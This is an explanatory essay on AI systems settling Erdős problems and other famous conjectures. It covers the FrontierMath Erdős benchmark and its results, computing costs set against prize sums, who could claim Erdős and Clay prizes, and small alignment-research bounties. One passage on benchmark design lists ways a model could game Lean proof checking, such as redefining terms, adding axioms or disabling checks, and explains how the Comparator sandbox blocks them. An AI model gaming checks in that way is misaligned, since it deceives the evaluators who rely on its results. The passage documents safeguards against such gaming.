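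Every ingredient was therefore in the literature. Others had used the same towers to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. According to Alon and colleagues, the new idea was to let the size of the field grow. For any one field, however large, the number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed power, so someone who tried a few fields and saw only Erdős's rate could reasonably have given up. The model's record of its reasoning includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look." The model produced the proof in one go, and people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The mathematicians simplified the proof further. The original used many small primes, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed that one was enough.

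The mathematicians' verdicts were much warmer than anything said about the January proofs. Alon thought that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had spent time on the problem, and called the solution "an outstanding achievement". Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation", and that no previous AI proof had come close to that. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the construction "intimidating". OpenAI had asked them to comment, but several had worked on the problem or related ones for years, and they published a complete proof alongside their opinions.

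The first explicit value of ε, from the parameters in the published version, is about 6 × 10^(−38), so n^ε reaches 2 only when n has roughly 5 × 10^36 digits. Sawin soon improved the choice of fields and got an exponent of 1.014, for which n^0.014 reaches 2 at about 3 × 10^21 points. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a page that tracks the record, lists further claims from the last ten days of May, reaching 1.0358. They came from amateurs and professionals, several of whom used ChatGPT to choose the parameters. As of June, nobody had verified anything above 1.014. Sawin also showed that this kind of construction cannot exceed about 1.243. The true exponent could still be anywhere from 1.014 to 4/3.

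Anthropic employees said soon afterwards that their model Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, they gave the problem to isolated copies of the model, which often took a different route from OpenAI's. The mathematician Daniel Litt thought the result was "a bit worse". By then the people running the test knew that the conjecture was false and that an AI model could prove this, so their result is weaker evidence than OpenAI's.

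Within weeks, four mathematicians including Bloom used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures, that for any finite set of numbers, either the sums of pairs or the products of pairs must be nearly as numerous as possible. They found sets of real numbers for which it fails, but the version for whole numbers remained open. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by its then unreleased model Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom call #90, #146 and #183 famous problems on which mathematicians had published numerous papers, and describe their solution by AI as "a watershed moment". Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five problems of that standing by August. Most of the other problems AI had solved were obscure, and the proofs were straightforward adaptations of known methods.

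### FrontierMath Erdős

Tao gave a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians in which he argued that most of this evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". As Adamczewski and Bloom report his reasons, there were four:

- "Successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody can work out a success rate.
- The companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used.
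- Outsiders can't tell how much a skilled mathematician steered the system through the prompts.
- A solution may have been partly or wholly in the model's training data, and it can be hard to say where reproducing a known argument ends and combining known techniques begins.

FrontierMath Erdős is an attempt to remove the first three objections and reduce the fourth. For this benchmark, Bloom picked 65 problems that were open in August 2026. He chose only problems whose solution, positive or negative, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had written it. He also required that no problem follow immediately from another, although seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which all sums of two members are different), a favourite subject of both Erdős and Bloom. The 65 problems became 68 conjectures, mainly because one problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour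 the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each.

Google DeepMind's library already had formal statements of 50 of the conjectures. The researchers generated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom checked them against the original problems. To solve a conjecture, a model must submit a Lean proof of the statement or its negation.

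A model could cheat by proving a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the claim becomes trivial, declaring the conjecture to be an axiom, or switching off part of Lean's checking. To prevent this, the benchmark uses Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox that the model can't reach, and compares the statement and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and reruns the entire proof through Lean's core checker. Readers then have to trust only Comparator, its sandbox, the core checker and the wording of the 68 statements.

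Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023 and run standard mathematical software. In the first round, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures and reached the $300 limit on the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

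Astra succeeded in two of 68 attempts, or 3%, though given random variation its true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%. It also disproved #1 in the same run, but this doesn't count because the researchers had underestimated the cost. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so they had used those for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. When they recalculated, the disproof had cost $405.

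They then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and it resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | What it asks | Answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed multiple of 2^n? | No | 2 of 4 |
| #74 | However slowly f(n) grows, is there a network that needs infinitely many colours, although you can make any n of its points two-colourable by deleting f(n) links? | No. If f(n) grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. | 6 of 6 |
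| #126 | Among the sums of pairs from n whole numbers, must more than any fixed multiple of log n different primes appear as divisors? | Yes, at least a fixed multiple of √n | 4 of 4 |
| #548 | Does a network with more than k−2 links per point on average contain every tree with k points? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, is there a two-colourable pattern such that a network avoiding it can have about n^α links and no more? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

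These figures show how much luck is involved. A single attempt at #548 would probably have failed, and someone who read only the first-round results would have concluded that the problem was beyond Astra. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, two to five on each, and all failed.

The proof of #548, a conjecture that Erdős and Vera Sós made in 1962, is short enough to outline. In a network with n points and m links, there are 2m(n−1)! ways to put the points in order and pick a later point linked to the first. For a tree with k points, an induction shows that if this number exceeds (k−2)n!, then in some order the points up to some position contain a copy of the tree with its root at the first point. Any network with more than (k−2)n/2 links exceeds this threshold, so it must contain the tree. Mathematicians had proved many special cases over six decades, and Chung had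 called the conjecture "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory".

### Problem #1

Bloom numbered this problem 1 because Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It dates from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 from 1 to 2^(n−1) form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is always at least some fixed multiple of 2^n, and offered $500 for a solution.

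The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 do slightly better than the powers of 2, because they have 16 different subset sums and their largest member is 7 instead of 8. By 1998 Tom Bohman had reduced N to about 0.22 × 2^n. Erdős and Leo Moser proved that N is at least a fixed multiple of 2^n/√n. If you pick a subset at random, its sum has a standard deviation of at most √n × N/2, so at least three quarters of the 2^n sums fall in an interval of length 2√n × N. The sums are all different whole numbers, so the interval must be long enough to hold them. The open question was whether the factor of √n could be removed from this bound.

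Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture by showing that for any ε, however small, such sets exist with N below ε × 2^n. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the proof as constructing larger and larger matrices whose determinants tend to zero, then building the sets from them. Bloom found it more natural to think in terms of lattices, which makes the role of the determinant fairly easy to see.

Start with a few base numbers and include each one together with its doubles. For the powers of 2 the only base number is 1. With the base numbers 10, 13 and 14 and one doubling, you get 10, 13, 14, 20, 26 and 28. Two subsets with equal sums would give an equation in which each of the six numbers appears on one side, on the other, or not at all. A base number and its double can together contribute any whole multiple of the base number from −3 to 3. So the subset sums are all different exactly when

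10x + 13y + 14z = 0

has no solution with x, y and z between −3 and 3, apart from all zeros. It has none. The nearest miss is 10 − 4 × 13 + 3 × 14 = 0, which needs a 4. The six numbers therefore work, and the largest is 28, while the largest of the first six powers of 2 is 32.

The solutions of such an equation form a lattice. If you drop the coordinate for the largest base number, each cell of the lattice has volume equal to that number, which is also the determinant of a matrix. To make the numbers small, you need a lattice with small cells and no nonzero point in the box of allowed multiples. The dropped coordinate must also stay in range, which cuts corners off the box and allows smaller cells. Without those cuts, no lattice could improve on the powers of 2. With three base numbers and many doublings, N can come down to about three eighths of 2^n. With more base numbers, the corners make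 up more of the box. The hard part of disproving the conjecture is finding lattices that use this extra room so well that the ratio of cell volume to box volume tends to zero.

Astra's proof does not show how many numbers a set needs before N falls below a given ε × 2^n, though Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work would fix this. Even with the proof, nobody knows whether N can get as low as the Erdős–Moser bound of 2^n/√n. Adamczewski and Bloom regard their summaries of all five solutions as placeholders until experts have written full papers. Bloom thinks #571 is the most difficult of the five and expects it to take some time to understand how its proof relates to earlier work.

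### October 2026

The number of benchmark problems solved rose from five to 17 of the 68 in under two months. Adamczewski and Bloom count every solution up to 29 October, regardless of who found it or the budget. Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The release contains only successes, so it can't show how often OpenAI's system fails. But Bloom fixed his list in August, before anyone knew which problems could be solved, so the quarter solved is a real proportion. That proportion doesn't measure what any one system can do for $300.

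In January, Tao thought AI tools could handle 1 or 2% of the open problems, the easy ones, with minimal help. Ten months later, a quarter of the problems Bloom had picked for their difficulty had been solved.

By 17 October, according to Willems, the database had recorded no newly resolved problems that month. Five problems had a solution in Lean but were still listed as unresolved, since somebody has to review a solution before the status changes. The most prominent AI results had not yet been peer reviewed by 18 October, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026) in *בינה מלאכותית ובעיות המתמטיקה של ארדוש*.

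By November, AI systems were solving much more famous problems than these. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that people had used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes. He had produced the proof with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day.

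## What happens to a prize when a machine can win it?

Erdős offered $500 for Problem #1, and the cheaper of the two disproofs by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra cost $405 in computing. Someone who paid for only that run could have claimed the prize and made a $95 profit. The other disproof cost $1,384, and two more attempts failed. Whether a prize covers the cost therefore depends mostly on how often attempts fail, which nobody knows beforehand.

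### What a solution costs

Adamczewski and Bloom list what each of Astra's successes cost at OpenAI's actual prices.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 (average $159) | 5 to 19 hours |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 (average $211) | 8 to 17 hours |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
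| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |

These sums leave out failed attempts. If an attempt costs c dollars on average and succeeds with probability p, a solver needs 1/p attempts on average, so a prize must be at least c/p to cover the cost of a solution. At $300 an attempt, a $10,000 prize covers the cost if 3% of attempts succeed. A $5,000 prize requires 6%, a $1,000 prize 30% and a $500 prize 60%. A $250 prize would not cover the cost even if every attempt succeeded.

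Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%) within the $300 limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost per resolution at roughly $10,000. At that rate, only the largest prize Erdős is known to have offered would break even. The actual cost was higher, because the researchers had metered Astra at about half its true price, and each failed attempt cost $545 to $572. The whole run cost about $37,000, or about $12,000 for each of its three resolutions, counting the $405 disproof of #1.

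Additional spending resolved more conjectures, but at a much higher cost for each. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and resolved five conjectures, or about $44,000 each. The first run had already resolved three of the five, so the rest of the money resolved only #548 and #571, at between $90,000 and $100,000 each.

Easier problems may not be much cheaper to resolve. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine of 353 formal statements "at the per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". That is one success for about every 39 problems tried. If the quoted cost applies to each problem tried, then at $300 per problem, each resolution cost nearly $12,000.

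Problems vary widely around these averages. Anyone who had known that Astra could resolve #74 could have won a $250 prize for about $159 of computing. But a solver usually can't tell #74 in advance from the 63 conjectures that Astra never resolved, and so has to pay for attempts on those too.

According to Quanta Magazine, people now discuss the solutions in terms of their computing cost. This looks like a better measure of difficulty than Erdős's guesses, but it is noisy. The most expensive success on #74 cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest. Bloom considers the proof of #571 the hardest of the five, yet one run on #1 cost more than twice as much.

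AI companies get publicity and a test of their models from working on prize problems, and they have not been doing it for the prize money. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Clay Institute's million-dollar problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents, and Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that they took 88 hours. In the Israeli business newspaper Globes, *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* relays a BBC report with estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for such problems. A $1 million prize would cover a small part of that, and an Erdős prize practically none.

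An amateur who pays a flat monthly fee for a chatbot can still profit from a small prize. Another attempt costs almost nothing extra, so even $25 is a gain if the answer is right.

Machines could also make the prizes more expensive for whoever has promised to pay them. In the 19 years to 2017, Graham and Chung paid three of about 21 prizes for graph problems, so a small fund was enough. In autumn 2026, people and AI systems solved a quarter of Bloom's hardest problems in about two months. If that continues, many of the outstanding prizes could be won within a year or two. The Foundation has no legal duty to pay them, but keeping its promise would then cost a substantial amount for the first time.

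### Who could collect an Erdős prize?

The unit distance problem (#90) is the obvious test case. Erdős raised his offer for a proof or disproof to $500 around 1995, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. An OpenAI model found the disproof, and the paper presenting it lists its author as "OpenAI".

The Combinatorics Foundation describes the prizes as rewards for "the person, or group, that first solved the problem". A company's research team could count as a group. None of the Foundation's conditions concerns how the solver worked, so using AI doesn't disqualify anyone. The requirement to publish in a peer-reviewed journal is harder to meet, and the most prominent AI results had not yet met it in mid-October. Nine mathematicians have written a shorter version of the disproof. If a journal printed theirs first, the published solution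 would carry the names of people who had checked and simplified the argument but not found it.

It is even less clear whom to pay for #1. OpenAI built the model, and Epoch AI ran it and paid for the computing. Bloom picked the problem for the benchmark and recast the argument in terms of lattices. Other experts may write the paper that a journal accepts. The Foundation can split a prize among several people who were all needed, or pay nothing.

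Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that a lot of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI", because the ideas were not his, but nothing in the Foundation's terms would stop him from claiming a prize for one. The publication rule therefore tends to favour people who publish an AI's proof under their own names over a company that openly credits its model.

It is unclear whether anyone has claimed an Erdős prize for an AI solution. The Foundation's page lists no payments, and Quanta Magazine's long account of the AI solutions doesn't mention a claim.

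### The Riemann hypothesis and the $1 million

The Clay Institute has the same difficulty with a much larger sum. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he announced on 20 November 2026, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. They fill 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis states that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes, is zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

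Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises his four-page note on the method. He began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. That proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for the whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He warned that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

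Software has confirmed Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis about as thoroughly as software can. On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean jointly stated that the proof is correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools first confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and separate checkers then validated the proof. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The joint statement covers the original hypothesis, but not the more general one that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

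Press reports often say the proof is 250,000 pages long. That number comes from Alpöge's note, which described a machine-written draft longer than that, but according to International Business Times he later apologised for a joke about it. The figure of 17 million lines is more reliable. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

The Institute has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC on 2 December that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era." The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the rest of his answer: "The conversations are ongoing. We haven't decided."

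Even a favourable decision would take years. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which date from 2018, a solution must appear in a refereed publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it. Alpöge has published no version that people can read, so the money could not go to him before the end of 2028. Several other provisions bear on his case:

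- The publication's referees must review and verify the paper, which nobody can do by reading 17 million lines. The Institute may relax this condition if experts it has chosen advise that the solution is likely to be correct.
- "Any person" may be eligible, apart from people connected with the Institute. The rules do not mention companies or software, and nothing in them requires the winner to understand the proof.
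- The Institute must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may give the earlier author a share.
- If the Institute can't settle who deserves the credit, it may decide to award no prize at all.

Interia's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* (2026), a Polish news report, describes a rival 940-page proof that two researchers released at the same time, after twelve years of work by conventional methods. Erdős promised his money to whoever was first, but the Institute's rules don't reserve the prize for the first solver. If both proofs are right, the Institute could pay one side, divide the prize or pay nobody.

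The Navier–Stokes result has already led to a quarrel over credit. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society welcomed the result as a milestone and noted that the paper has OpenAI as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. According to Globes, critics accused the company of relying on other researchers' earlier work more than it had admitted. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had written papers on related equations with Alpöge, alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

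The Institute is large enough to appoint a committee of experts to examine a plausible solution to one of its problems, and it assumes that such a solution will be "effectively unmissable". Steve Butler, who handles the Foundation's claims, has no comparable committee, and he can't assume that people will notice a solution to a $100 problem that few of them have heard of.

### Checking and understanding

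Finding a proof used to take far more work than checking it, so few people claimed to have one, and a payer could rely on a journal's unpaid referees to check it. For many problems, AI has now made checking the larger task. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he sees more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages by people who asked an AI to find a proof, check it and write it up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said.

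The second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, shows how much work careful checking takes. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and received 39 submissions. Thirty expert referees judged them, with two or three on each, which means between 78 and 117 reports. The referees found at least one acceptable solution for seven of the ten problems. The organisers would have to find referees again for every new system.

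Lean removes most of the work of checking proofs. A program can reject any number of wrong proofs, and a sponsor who accepts only Lean proofs leaves claimants to write them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why a computer can be trusted to check another computer's work. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against basic axioms, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The kernel also follows fixed logical rules, unlike the statistical models that write the proofs.

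But a claimant may fail to formalize a correct argument in Lean, often because it uses standard results that nobody has yet added to the library. An all-Lean contest would turn such people away. It would also give no credit for other results that mathematicians may value highly, such as a proof that settling the conjecture would also settle a famous open problem. People still have to check the wording of the statement and search for earlier solutions.

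Checking a proof in Lean doesn't make it easier to understand. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that for most of the history of mathematics, people could check a proof only by following it, so convincing them that a result was true also meant explaining why. James Maynard, who shared in the solution of the prime-gap problem, said he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was right. According to International Business Times, he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

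The same happens with short proofs, on a smaller scale. Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six disproofs of #74 contain three distinct arguments and its four proofs of #126 contain another three, though they call this a first impression after a superficial look. One more proof of #126 would cost about $200, but it takes an expert to decide whether it contains anything new. An Erdős prize pays whoever first proves the result and nothing to the expert.

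### Who still works on the problems?

Noga Alon, who by his own estimate has settled a few dozen Erdős problems, no longer works on them. He told Quanta Magazine that since AI began solving them "there is no point anymore". Tao has also left the community around Bloom's site but, according to Quanta, he wanted to get on with his work.

Others have joined in. Liam Price, Tao's co-author on #1196, dropped out of college. Van Doorn took six months off from his customer-service job in 2024 because he could see the models improving and wanted to finish some projects while they could still be his own. He now says AI systems "are clearly better at thinking and doing math than I am". He uses them in his research and rewrites their proofs to be simpler and more general. Strangers write to ask if he would like to think about a problem with them. He compares doing mathematics to playing the piano, which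 people don't give up just because a machine plays better.

The problems are now easier to attempt but less attractive to some of the people best able to judge the answers. This matters for a prize, because much of its value to a solver was the honour of succeeding where good mathematicians had failed. Alon's remark suggests that this honour shrinks if a machine might do the same next week. Price and van Doorn don't seem to mind, but one of them depends on professionals to check his results, and professionals now have less reason to take part. Several first-rate mathematicians have also moved to AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI in July 2026, on the day he received the Fields Medal.

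Some commentators outside the Erdős community worry about mathematics as a whole. The Week quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who asks how anyone will justify funding a university department if AI can advance knowledge faster and more cheaply. Another mathematician, Eugenia Cheng, doesn't think the Riemann proof is mathematics at all. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering.

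### Is a good question worth more now?

One can also argue the opposite, that a well-chosen question becomes more valuable when solutions are easier to produce. An editorial in The Post, also quoted in The Week, says that AI has "made mathematical expertise more valuable", because producing proofs "was never the whole job". Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

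If an open conjecture has a 1% chance of being settled each year, its sponsor has about a one in ten chance of seeing an answer within a decade. If a machine can settle it in a day for a few hundred dollars, the sponsor gets the answer while it is still useful. The choice of question then matters more, because a good question gives the sponsor an answer they can use, while a poor one takes money and expert attention away from better questions.

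The unit distance problem supports this view. Bloom and three colleagues were able to adapt the techniques of OpenAI's counterexample to the question about sums and products within weeks, probably because experts had quickly understood and shortened the proof. Bloom's list has also become more valuable, since companies and research groups now pay for computing to attack its problems. He collected them for his own use and has never offered a prize for any of them.

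The main difficulty is that the best Erdős problems were valuable largely for what people discovered while trying to solve them. Szemerédi's regularity lemma came from years of work on the question about evenly spaced numbers. A machine that proved the theorem in a day might have used the same lemma, but somebody would have had to pick it out from the other steps and see that it was useful elsewhere. That is likely with a proof the length of the unit distance paper. The Riemann proof will be a much harder test, and Alpöge says he intends to understand it and "to write it properly".

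It is also uncertain whether choosing questions will stay a human job. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, so Astra's results are no evidence either way. Even Erdős, who had better judgment about this than almost anyone, could not tell in advance which of his questions would grow into a theory. A sponsor who wants to benefit from cheap solutions would need some of that judgment, or would have to pay someone who has it.

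## Which alignment conjectures have carried small bounties, and what happened?

The clear examples come from two sponsors. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, offered prizes for two questions about matrices. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, alignment researchers who publish mostly on LessWrong, offered prizes for two conjectures about shared concepts.

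| Offer | Question in plain words | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, May 2023 | Two questions: can a fast algorithm complete a partly known matrix, or at least tell whether a completion exists? | $5,000 each | Nobody answered either in full. ARC paid three partial prizes of $500. |
| Wentworth and Lorell, April 2025 | If two observations share a fuzzy common cause, do they also share a sharp one? | $500 | The sponsors' own proof failed. Lorell proved the conjecture with AI help in August 2026. |
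| Wentworth and Lorell, May 2025 | Do two observations always have a largest piece of shared information? | $500 | An outsider claims a counterexample. |

Four questions are too few to estimate how often small bounties work. Both sponsors also reached largely the same readers, and a bounty that got no replies would be easy to miss.

### Two questions about incomplete matrices ($5,000 each)

ARC wants to estimate properties of a neural network, such as how much its output varies, from the network's weights rather than by running it on many inputs. It would start with a rough guess (for instance, that two parts of the network vary independently) and correct it as more facts come in. ARC calls efficient algorithms that do this heuristic estimators. According to its *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, the two questions are closely related to one of the simplest cases for which ARC had not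 found such an algorithm.

The covariance of two quantities measures how strongly they vary together. The covariances among n quantities form an n × n matrix, with the variances on the diagonal. You can calculate the variance of any weighted sum of the quantities from this matrix, and a variance can't be negative, so some matrices are impossible. A matrix that gives no weighted sum a negative variance is called positive semidefinite, or PSD.

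In **Question 1**, you are given m entries of the matrix, including the diagonal, and must decide whether any choice of the missing entries makes it PSD. Suppose four quantities each have variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 between the first and second, the second and third, and the third and fourth, but −0.9 between the first and fourth. You can picture the quantities as arrows of length 1 whose covariance is the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of about 26°, so the first and fourth arrows are at most 78° apart, and their covariance must be at least 0.2. Because the given covariance is −0.9, no choice of the two missing covariances makes this matrix PSD.

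ARC wanted an algorithm that takes about n × m steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100,000, that is a billion steps, while the ordinary test takes about a trillion even when the matrix is complete.

**Question 2** concerns the product AAᵀ, which is PSD for any matrix A. Each entry of the product takes about n multiplications, so computing m entries takes about n × m steps. ARC asked whether you could find, in roughly the same time, a full PSD matrix that agrees with the product in those m entries. The product itself meets this condition, but computing all of it takes too long.

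ARC would also pay for a negative answer if it rested on a hardness assumption already in the literature. It offered smaller sums for partial progress, including anything that helped with "realizing we should give up on it".

Readers first found a fault in the wording. *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, as Christiano posted it on LessWrong on 3 May (paulfchristiano, 2023), did not say that the diagonal was known. A commenter pointed out a 2 × 2 case in which one quantity has variance 0 but covariance 1 with another, which is impossible whatever the missing entry is. Such cases were irrelevant to what ARC wanted to know, so Christiano, who unlike Erdős was available to explain what he had meant, changed the question.

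Another commenter argued that Question 1 was very likely intractable, but withdrew the argument after noticing that it relied on a theorem about a different kind of completion. Someone also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It generated a solution to Question 1, but when the user told it to check for errors, it retracted the solution and labeled the problem open. Someone suggested in reply that GPT-4 would have been just as likely to label a very easy question open.

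Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos identified precision as the main difficulty. ARC wanted an algorithm in which each extra decimal digit of accuracy adds a fixed amount of work. If most entries are missing, a natural way to complete the matrix is to fill the gaps with zeros and then test whether the result is PSD. The fast methods for testing matrices that are mostly zeros multiply the work with each extra digit. This suggested, but didn't prove, that ARC had asked for too much. ARC came to suspect the same and offered to pay for a less demanding version of Question 1. It kept the contest open until the end of September but said it didn't expect new entries to win.

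ARC then paid $500 each to Elad Hazan, who had solved a related problem, to Bagchi and Stavrianos jointly, and to Shalev Ben-David, who had connected the problem to a known quantity called the gamma-2 norm. In *Matrix completion prize results* (2023), ARC concluded that the problems are hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution. For $1,500, it had learned roughly how hard the problems were, which was useful in deciding whether to keep trying. Christiano guessed that an algorithm with the weaker dependence on precision existed. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented such solutions in January 2024, after the contest had closed.

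ARC's next large prizes took a different form, a 2026 contest with a total prize pool of at least $100,000. Programs estimate the behaviour of random neural networks from their weights while software counts the arithmetic they use. A footnote in ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". Most of the contest is decided by scores, but ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for whichever method most improves ARC's understanding. ARC is less interested in opaque code that a language model has optimised. It has to judge these entries at its own discretion because no formal statement can specify the insight it is paying for.

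### Natural latents ($500)

Wentworth and Lorell want to know when two minds that model the same world differently can translate each other's concepts. An AI system can protect something you care about only if its model contains something that corresponds to your concept. Natural latents were their main subject in 2023 and 2024, according to *The Plan*, Wentworth's research update.

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Wentworth and Lorell set two conditions on a latent Λ for two observations X₁ and X₂. In the formulas, I(A; B | C) is the number of bits you learn about B from A when you already know C, and ε is the allowed error.

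- **Mediation:** I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε. Once you know the latent, one observation tells you almost nothing about the other.
- **Redundancy:** I(X₁; Λ | X₂) ≤ ε and I(X₂; Λ | X₁) ≤ ε. Once you have either observation, the other tells you almost nothing more about the latent.

A commenter on the offer used an example with two noisy measurements of one quantity. An example of this kind has 32 labeled coins whose chances of heads run from 0 to 1 in equal steps. You draw one coin and count the heads in two separate runs of 200 tosses. The label is the latent. It mediates perfectly, because the two counts are independent once you know which coin you have. It is also fairly redundant, because the second count sharpens your estimate of the coin by a factor of only about √2, or half a bit, while the two counts share nearly three bits of information.

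A latent that meets these conditions is a stochastic natural latent. A drawback is that the label still qualifies if you attach random digits to it, because they are independent of everything you observe. A deterministic natural latent rules this out. It must mediate, and either observation alone must nearly determine it, so H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The coin's label fails this test. Neighbouring coins differ by only about 6.5 heads in 200, while the count for a fair coin typically differs from its average by about 7, so one count leaves nearly two bits of uncertainty. With a million coins, one count would leave about 17 bits, and the second would still remove only half a bit.

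You could replace the label with something coarser, such as whether the coin favours heads. Either count is usually enough to determine this, but the coarser label no longer mediates between the counts, because among coins that favour heads, a high first count still predicts a high second one. The conjecture was that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with an error of roughly ε. The sponsors would accept 2ε or 3ε, but reserved judgment on anything much larger.

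The case with no error is easy. If we link each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it, the values fall into separate blocks. Perfect redundancy means that the latent has the same distribution throughout a block, so it can give no information about the observations beyond which block they are in. Perfect mediation then requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent within each block. The block's name is therefore a natural latent, and either observation determines it.

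Wentworth and Lorell offered the $500 on 21 April 2025. They wanted a proof so that they could use the deterministic version without losing generality. In that version, the translation between minds is an ordinary function, while the stochastic version requires an awkward translation with a random step.

### The proof that failed

Nobody claimed the prize. After four months, the sponsors announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", and closed the bounty. In early September they published *Natural Latents* (2025), the cleaner paper they had hoped to write. Its introduction relied on the theorem for generality.

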